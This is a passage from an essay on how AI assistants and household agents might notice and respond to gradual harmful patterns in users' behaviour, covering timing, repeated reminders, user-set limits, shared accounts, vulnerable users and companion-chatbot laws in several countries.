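> "Lately you've asked me about messages like this around fifteen times a week, up from about twice a week six months ago. Work may just be harder now, or my answers may not settle things for long. How does it look to you?"

The user can check the count and reject either explanation. The second explanation attributes part of the problem to the assistant's answers. This is honest, because those answers may be keeping the worry going, and it makes the remark easier to hear. The final question has no obviously correct answer.

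To follow the counsellors' sequence fully, the assistant would first ask, "Can I mention something I've noticed about these questions?" This adds a few words and lets the user say no before hearing anything unwelcome. But late at night the request can alarm an anxious user, who may imagine something far worse than a count. For a small matter such as the wine, a plain question about next week's order may be gentler than asking permission first.

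The assistant's next reply depends on the user's answer. If the user says that a new manager criticises every email, the assistant can accept that and help with the manager. If the user says, "I know, it's getting silly," that is change talk, and the assistant can ask what they would like to be different. It might then suggest self-recording, one of the ingredients from the alcohol research. The user would write down what they fear each time they send an email, and add what happened when the reply comes. From these notes, the user might also learn some of what instant reassurance keeps them from learning, though nobody has tested this.

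### Timing

A remark is easiest to act on just before a decision, but that is also when it is most likely to feel like an obstacle. If the agent mentions the wine while the user is placing Friday's order, the user wants wine and the agent is in the way. If the agent mentions it on Monday, when the user is planning the week's shopping, present bias has less influence and changing the order takes less willpower.

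The assistant should also wait until daytime to raise its worry. At midnight the user wants relief, and a remark about their habits in place of an answer would feel like a refusal. The assistant could answer the email question and suggest looking at the pattern the next day. It should then bring up the pattern in the next daytime conversation the user starts, rather than send an alert in the middle of a working afternoon. *Safety Nudges* cites research showing that interruptions increase stress and effort.

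A routine occasion avoids some of the awkwardness. The agent could raise the wine during the twice-yearly review of standing orders described earlier.

### Repeating a remark, and what to do after "leave it"

The trials support raising a pattern once or a few times. The alcohol conversations took at most five sessions, and the Norwegian customers got one call, after which their losses stayed lower for a year. But frequent messages lose their effect. *Safety Nudges* notes that people pay less attention to repeated security warnings and follow them less, and *Active nudging towards digital well-being* found that phone users began to return to their old habits after a few days of nudges.

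Suppose the first remark has an expected benefit of 5 units, each repeat has half the benefit of the one before, and every remark causes 1 unit of annoyance. The first three remarks are worth 5, 2.5 and 1.25, but the fourth is worth only 0.63, so the assistant should stop at three. If annoyance grows with each repeat, it should stop sooner. These numbers are invented, but they show why a possible benefit isn't enough to justify another reminder.

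When a user says "leave it", the assistant should stop raising the subject. Rewording the point the next day, or adding a hint to an order confirmation, would threaten the freedom the user has just asserted. The refusal is also poor evidence of a problem. A user with a new partner and a user who is hiding their drinking may both be irritated, so an assistant that treated irritation as denial would become more confident that there was a problem even when there was none.

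The assistant has to keep the instruction in memory as an explicit, dated record. If a summary of old chats omits it, the assistant will raise the subject again in March as if for the first time, and the user will conclude that saying no has no effect. The record should also state what the instruction covers. "Leave it" about the wine doesn't apply to a bill that has doubled, and it doesn't prevent the assistant from responding to an emergency.

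It's harder to know whether to raise a pattern again if it gets much worse after the user has refused to discuss it. If requests for reassurance have risen from fifteen a week to forty, the user's refusal was about a different situation. The assistant can prepare for this when the user first refuses, by saying that it will drop the subject and asking whether the user would want to hear about it again if the number changed a lot. If the user says no to that too, the assistant should not bring it up again.

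### Agreeing in advance on what to mention

Raising a pattern is easier if the user has said beforehand what they want to hear about. A user might tell the agent, "If I order more than two bottles a week for a month, tell me on a Sunday, on my phone." This sets the threshold, the time and the channel, and it keeps the remark off the kitchen speaker. When the agent later raises the pattern, it is following the user's own instruction, so the user has less reason to feel that the remark threatens their freedom.

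Reminders that people set for themselves have had some success. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* describes a trial of an app that showed a full-screen message when users passed a time limit they had chosen. They spent less time on their most problematic apps but became no more confident in their ability to control their use. They may have relied on the reminder to limit their use, in which case the benefit could end when they delete the app.

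Few people will look for such a feature in a settings menu. Chapman and Steinberg report that often fewer than 2% of minors used the platforms' safety tools, and that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional break reminder. An assistant could ask one direct question about it during setup, and ask again after a month, when the user has a better idea of what the assistant records.

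Users may also choose the mildest option. In *Your screen time app is keeping track*, people preferred apps that only track phone use to apps that restrict it, although they expected tracking to be less effective. They were probably right. In a field study of 242 people, tracking improved users' knowledge of their phone use but was less likely to reduce it. A user who agrees to a monthly count of bottles may be choosing a feature they will look at and ignore. That is their decision, but a developer shouldn't treat the number of people who switch the feature on as evidence that it helps.

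An agreement about named habits will also miss patterns that nobody foresaw. The invented user might have listed alcohol and spending on the first day, but probably wouldn't have thought to list questions about whether emails sounded rude. The assistant can cover such patterns with a broader question, which the user can say yes to without predicting what will go wrong: "If something you ask me for changes a lot over a few months, would you like me to tell you, whatever it is?" In a shared home, each adult has to answer for themselves, so that one partner can't sign up to receive remarks about the other.

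## What to do if the pattern continues

Suppose the agent has mentioned the wine once, the user has replied "I know, it's fine", and the orders stay at four bottles a week. The table lists the agent's options for the next order, from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What would justify it | Who must have agreed | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep helping | The user has seen the pattern and accepts it, or nobody can name a setback | Only the user making the request | The agent keeps contributing to a real harm |
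| Help differently, by coaching or suggesting a person to ask | The usual help keeps the problem going | The user, who should know that the help has changed | Someone who wanted an email gets a lesson |
| Offer limits the user sets | The user wants to change and doubts their self-control | The user, at a calm moment | A generous limit starts to feel like a target |
| Add friction, a small delay or extra step before an action that stays available | The user often regrets the action soon afterwards | The user, or all users through a setting they can see and change | It slows down people who have nothing to regret |
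| Decline one part of a request | The user asked for this earlier, the part wrongs someone else, or the danger is serious | The user in advance, except where there is serious danger or a wrong to someone else | The user turns to a less careful product |
| Tell someone else | Grave and immediate danger, or the user's own standing request | The user, who has chosen the person and the occasions | The other person misuses the information, or the user stops confiding |

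The agent shouldn't move down the table just because the pattern has continued. If the user has heard the figures and wants the wine, a fifth month of the same orders adds little new information. A stronger response needs a new reason, such as a higher risk or an earlier request from the user. In an emergency the agent may have to skip several steps.

### Changing the help

For the user who seeks reassurance every night, changing the kind of help would work better than limiting it. The assistant could give an honest opinion of the email once, then suggest keeping the notes on fears and replies described earlier. If the user asks again about the same email, the assistant could point out that nothing has changed since its first answer and suggest asking a colleague who knows the recipient. As in the SPACE programme for anxious children, the assistant should offer more support as it reduces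 reassurance.

The assistant should tell the user about the change. If it quietly made its answers vaguer to discourage questions, it would be manipulating the user, and an anxious person might take the vagueness as a sign that the email really was rude. It could say, "I'll tell you what I think once, and then help you wait for the reply. Is that all right?" If the user says no, the assistant can still answer honestly without claiming more certainty than it has.

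When the user asks for help cancelling another dinner, the assistant could offer two drafts, one that cancels and one that says the user will come for an hour. The user can still cancel, but has another option. The second draft would become tiresome if the user had already explained that they dislike the host.

### Declining, and where the user goes next

An agent can sometimes decline part of a task and do the rest. If the user asks it to cancel dinner with a friend and invent a sick child as the excuse, it can send the cancellation without the lie. The friend has an interest in not being deceived, and that is reason enough whether or not the user is becoming isolated. The agent has no such reason to refuse to order wine for a competent adult who has heard the figures. Refusing would be hard paternalism unless the user had asked the agent to refuse such orders.

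Refusals also lead some users to order elsewhere. Suppose a late takeaway leaves the user 2 units worse off when the agent orders it, and 3 units worse off when the user orders it through a delivery app that promotes larger meals. Compared with placing the order, declining leaves a user who goes to bed 2 units better off and a user who orders through the app 1 unit worse off. Among 100 such users, declining does more good than harm only if at least 34 go to bed. The agent couldn't tell from its records how many did, because they omit orders placed elsewhere.

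These numbers are invented, but a developer could estimate the real ones by asking a random sample of users what they did after a refusal. The results would probably vary by product. Users can easily buy wine elsewhere, but few have a second assistant already set up to move money between their accounts.

### Precommitment

A refusal is easier to defend if the user arranged it through precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices in advance. In the standard example, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to ignore any request to untie him.

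Gambling companies commonly let customers cap their deposits or exclude themselves from gambling altogether for a fixed time. GAMSTOP, Britain's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, blocks a person from every company licensed in Great Britain for six months, a year or five years, and the person can't cancel during that time. If only one company blocked them, they could easily switch to a competitor.

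People who ban themselves from casinos often gamble anyway. In 2000 Robert Ladouceur and colleagues surveyed 220 people who had signed up for a ban from a Quebec casino. Among those who had been through an earlier ban, 30% said they had stopped gambling while it lasted, but 36% had gone back to the casino and half had gambled on something else. The survey can't show how much they would have gambled without a ban, and people who sign up for one are already trying to stop.

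Deposit limits have been tested more rigorously. Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned about 4,300 customers of a Finnish online gambling company to see either a prompt to set a limit or no prompt. Many more of the prompted customers set one, but the groups' losses over the next 90 days did not differ. Customers chose their own limits, and a limit well above what someone normally spends doesn't change their spending.

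A household agent that lets users limit their orders could show them their recent weekly totals when they choose a limit. If someone who orders four bottles a week sets a limit of six, the agent can say that this limit would not have affected any week so far. The user may still want six, as protection against a bad week.

### When the user lifts the limit

A limit matters only when the user wants to break it, which is also when they are most likely to cancel it. Suppose a user tells their agent in the morning not to order takeaway after ten at night, then at eleven says, "Forget that, I'm hungry." Both instructions are explicit and come from the same person. The limit does nothing if the agent always follows the latest instruction, but the user loses control of the agent if it always follows the first.

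A delay can resolve much of this. British gambling rules let customers lower a limit at once, but an increase takes effect only after 24 hours and only if the customer confirms it again. In the earlier takeaway example, the meal seemed worth 0.5 at eleven at night but −1 when the user considered it in advance. The user would therefore lift the limit if the change applied that night, but not if it took effect the next day.

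Now suppose the user has changed jobs, no longer has to get up early, and expects a later harm of 2 instead of 5. Lifting the limit from tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5, so this user lifts it. The delay stops most impulses but still allows a considered change of mind, and the agent doesn't have to judge which is which. The agent should ask for the second confirmation in the morning, because by eleven the next night the user will be hungry again.

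The delay is a drawback when the user has a good and urgent reason to lift the limit, as when friends arrive unexpectedly and everyone wants dinner. To allow for this, the user can name exceptions when setting the limit, or allow themselves two overrides a month. The delay also does little against a craving that lasts for days, because the user will still want the drink at breakfast. And it won't reveal that a user's preferences have adapted to the habit, since someone who has given up on drinking less will calmly confirm the change.

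A reasonable limit of this kind expires automatically, for example after a month, and never covers food, medicine or contact with other people. The user should be able to see it at any time. It binds only the agent, so someone who wants the takeaway badly enough can still phone the restaurant. For most household purchases, that is an acceptable way around the limit.

If the user set no delay in advance, the agent has weaker grounds for imposing one. It can remind them of what they said that morning and ask whether they still want to override it. If they say yes, it should place the order.

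### Shared accounts

Limits are harder to apply when the agent serves several people. Suppose two partners share an account and one tells the agent to order no more than two bottles a week. Applying the limit to both would let one adult restrict the other, while letting either partner lift it alone would leave it with no protective effect. The agent can avoid both problems by applying each limit only to the orders of the person who set it. A cap on spending from their joint money is different and needs both partners to agree.

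One partner may also ask how much wine the other, Sam, has been ordering. The agent has the records, so saying it doesn't know would be a lie, and "I'd rather not discuss Sam's drinking" would reveal almost as much as the figure. If it refused only when there was something to hide, the refusal would reveal that there was. It needs a reply that it gives whatever the records show, such as "I don't share one person's orders with another, but you could ask Sam."

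The asker may have a good reason, such as worry about a partner's drinking. Without opening Sam's records, the agent can give the total spent, talk about the asker's worry, and suggest where families of heavy drinkers find support. Requests to track another adult's movements, cancelled plans or late-night questions deserve particular caution, because a controlling partner would sound just as concerned.

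### A parent and a teenager

Parents have authority over a child that no adult has over a partner, but it shrinks as the child grows up. A parent can decide that a ten-year-old's assistant stops working at eight in the evening. When a sixteen-year-old asks an assistant every night whether friends are angry, the parent has reason to know about serious danger but less of a right to read the questions.

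The teenager should know beforehand what the parent can see. If they find out afterwards that the family assistant has been reporting on them, they will probably take their questions to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Revealing some questions would also put them at risk at home, for example if they are gay and their parents are hostile. An overview of hours and broad activities shows the parent a change in habits but exposes less than a list of topics.

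### An older person with failing memory

An older user with memory loss may ask fifteen times a day when their daughter is coming. That is as often as the user who worries about emails, but this user asks because they have forgotten the answer. Withholding it would teach them nothing and cause distress. The agent should answer kindly each time, and perhaps leave the answer on a screen.

Duplicate orders are a good place to add friction, such as a quick question. If a person orders the same coffee on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the agent can say, "A packet came yesterday. Would you like another?" Few people would object to this, and someone buying coffee for a party can just say yes.

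People with failing memory still have the right to make their own decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can do so until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that they can't. Capacity also depends on the decision, so someone may be able to choose their dinner but not understand a loan. An agent can't assess this from a shopping list, but if it notices that the same bill was paid twice, it can ask about it.

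It is best to agree on a response early, while the person can still choose. They might say, "If I pay someone new more than £500, hold the payment for a day and tell my daughter." If they later revoke this precommitment, how the agent should respond depends on the circumstances. If they cancel the rule because they have quarrelled with the daughter, the agent has reason to comply. If they cancel it during a call with someone who claims to be from the bank, and can't explain what the payment is for, the earlier instruction deserves more weight.

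Philosophers disagree about how much authority a person's earlier wishes should have after they develop dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes people form while competent should govern their later care. Rebecca Dresser replied that the person living now has interests of their own, which may no longer match those wishes. Someone who once valued privacy above everything may now be happiest spending all afternoon on the phone with their daughter. On either view, an agent can easily justify holding a large payment for a day, since the person can still make it tomorrow.

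### The medication-reminder robot

In *Scientific American* in 2010, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson described a robot they had built, a small humanoid model called Nao, that brings patients their medicine at the right time. If a patient doesn't take it, the robot weighs its duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. It then chooses between waiting, reminding the patient and notifying a doctor.

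A doctor gives the robot the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, along with the drug's greatest benefit and how long the patient has before losing it. The robot uses these figures to work out how far each possible action would satisfy or violate each duty, and it updates the result as time passes. Waiting respects the patient's autonomy most, and notifying the doctor respects it least. The robot reminds the patient once a reminder becomes preferable to silence, and notifies the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

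The Andersons used a learning program to set the weights instead of writing them by hand. They gave it cases on which ethicists agree, and it inferred a general rule that fits those judgments.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the harm from missing a heart drug grows by 0.5 units an hour, a reminder intrudes on the patient by 1 unit, and an email to the doctor intrudes by 3. The robot reminds the patient after two hours and emails the doctor after six. It does nothing about a missed vitamin if missing it never causes more than 0.5 units of harm.

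Under the rule, respect for the patient's choice counts against every intervention, not only the drastic ones, a feature many assistants lack. But the rule depends on figures that nobody can supply for a cancelled dinner, though a doctor can supply them for a drug. It also treats all refusals alike, whether the patient forgot the pill or stopped taking it because it makes them sick.

Its main weakness for cumulative harm is that the calculation starts again with each dose. If a patient takes the heart drug five hours late every day, the robot reminds the patient each time but never tells the doctor, who would want to know after a month of late doses. The robot would need to keep a second count across doses, like the running total for wine orders, and the patient would need to have agreed to that report as well.

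Notifying a doctor is also easier to justify because the doctor is already treating the patient, has a duty of confidentiality and can change the prescription. None of this applies when a household agent emails a relative about wine.

### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require action after a crisis or a set amount of time. California's SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least once every three hours of continuing use, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Each year, they must report the number of crisis referrals to the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A company could comply fully without learning anything about users who are slowly becoming more isolated.

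New York requires operators to tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is not required more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

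Of these rules, only China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, require a provider to respond to signs of dependence in an individual user. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, shows two separate duties in Article 18. When a provider finds that a user is becoming overly dependent or addicted, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as another response to signs of dependence, but Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, lists the two duties separately, as the translation does.

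The measures don't define overdependence or specify how far back a provider must look. The prescribed response is also weak, because the hypothetical user already knows that the assistant is a machine, and a pop-up reminding them would not help them wait for a reply to an email. Other articles address the cause more directly. They prohibit providers from pandering to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from making the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

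Chinese providers must intervene and promptly reach a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss. Users have to supply these contact details when they register. Reaching the contact could stop an older person from sending their savings to a fraudster. It could also alert an abusive spouse that their partner is desperate, since the duty makes no exception for a contact who is contributing to the harm.

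Caixin Global (2026) reported that the rules had prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable personas in their chatbots. Disabling personas ends some unhealthy attachments, but it also takes the feature away from people who were using it well, and some users may look for a replacement with fewer safeguards. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) hardly explains the companies' caution by itself, since two days of violations could cost that much in New York. Chinese regulators can also order a service to stop.

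British law explicitly recognises cumulative harm. Under section 234 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, harm from content includes harm that arises when someone encounters a kind of content repeatedly, or in combination with another kind. Revealing Reality's *Research into risk factors that may lead children to harm online* worked backwards from cases in which children had come to harm, and found that the most severe harm followed cumulative exposure. But when asked, the children mostly recalled single shocking items.

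But the Act covers less than its definition suggests. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025), from the regulator that enforces the Act, applies the idea of cumulative harm to material that already belongs to a harmful category, such as content promoting eating disorders or depression, and to other content that makes that material riskier. A hundred exchanges that are harmless in every respect would not qualify. For harms outside its listed categories, the Act also excludes risks from the content's financial impact or from the safety of goods it features.

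Enforcement has been slow even for social media. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, wrote in its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) that Ofcom had found that several providers with recommender systems failed to explain how they reduce the risks of cumulative exposure.

Many chatbots fall outside the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), it doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and doesn't produce pornography. The Act may therefore cover an assistant that searches the web, but it doesn't cover a pure companion. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers power to extend the Act to AI services, but only to deal with illegal AI-generated content and serious listed offences. A second law lets ministers restrict children's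 access to online services and features, and the government has consulted on time limits for children's use of chatbots. On 24 November 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions.

| Law | Elapsed time | Crisis | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Referral to crisis services | No duty |
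| New York companion law | Not-a-human notice every three hours for everyone | Referral to crisis services | No duty |
| China's measures | Reminder every two hours | Intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact | Pop-up when the provider finds signs of dependence |
| UK Online Safety Act | No reminder duty | No duty to refer a chatbot user to help | Repeated or combined exposure to harmful content |

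None of these laws would require an agent to do anything about the wine. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that New York excludes systems used primarily for efficiency improvements or technical assistance. China excludes work assistants and similar services without continuing emotional interaction. The nightly reassurance is more likely to bring a product under the Chinese measures, which cover emotional support, so the same agent could have legal duties about the user's worries but not their shopping.

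Australia may soon require online services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. In November 2026 its lower house passed an amendment that would do this, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment would not ban children from using chatbots.

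### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Some developers have built ways to alert another person without waiting for a law to require it. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off its memory. The parent can't read the teenager's chats, but if the system detects signs of acute distress, human reviewers examine the case and can alert the parent. Neither the alert nor the set hours respond to harm that builds up gradually.

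Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, came closer to reporting a pattern. From March 2025, teenagers could have it email a parent each week with their average daily time on the service and the characters they talked to most, but not the conversations. A parent who kept the emails could notice if the daily time doubled over a few months. The company stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November, so few families had long to use the emails this way.

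Adults need to choose the contact themselves. OpenAI has described an opt-in version in which ChatGPT could, in severe cases, reach a contact the user has named. A user could set up something similar for gradual changes, for example by asking the agent to message their sister if the user cancels every plan for two months. The agent could write only "Alex asked me to suggest that you call", which would involve the sister without giving her the agent's record.

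False alarms do more harm here than in a private remark, because the user can't take back what the sister has heard. The agent should therefore tell the user first and leave time to object, unless delay could endanger someone's life. If the user objects, the agent has the same conflict between two instructions as with the takeaway limit, but removing a contact should take effect at once rather than after a delay, because the user may have fallen out with the sister or become afraid of her.
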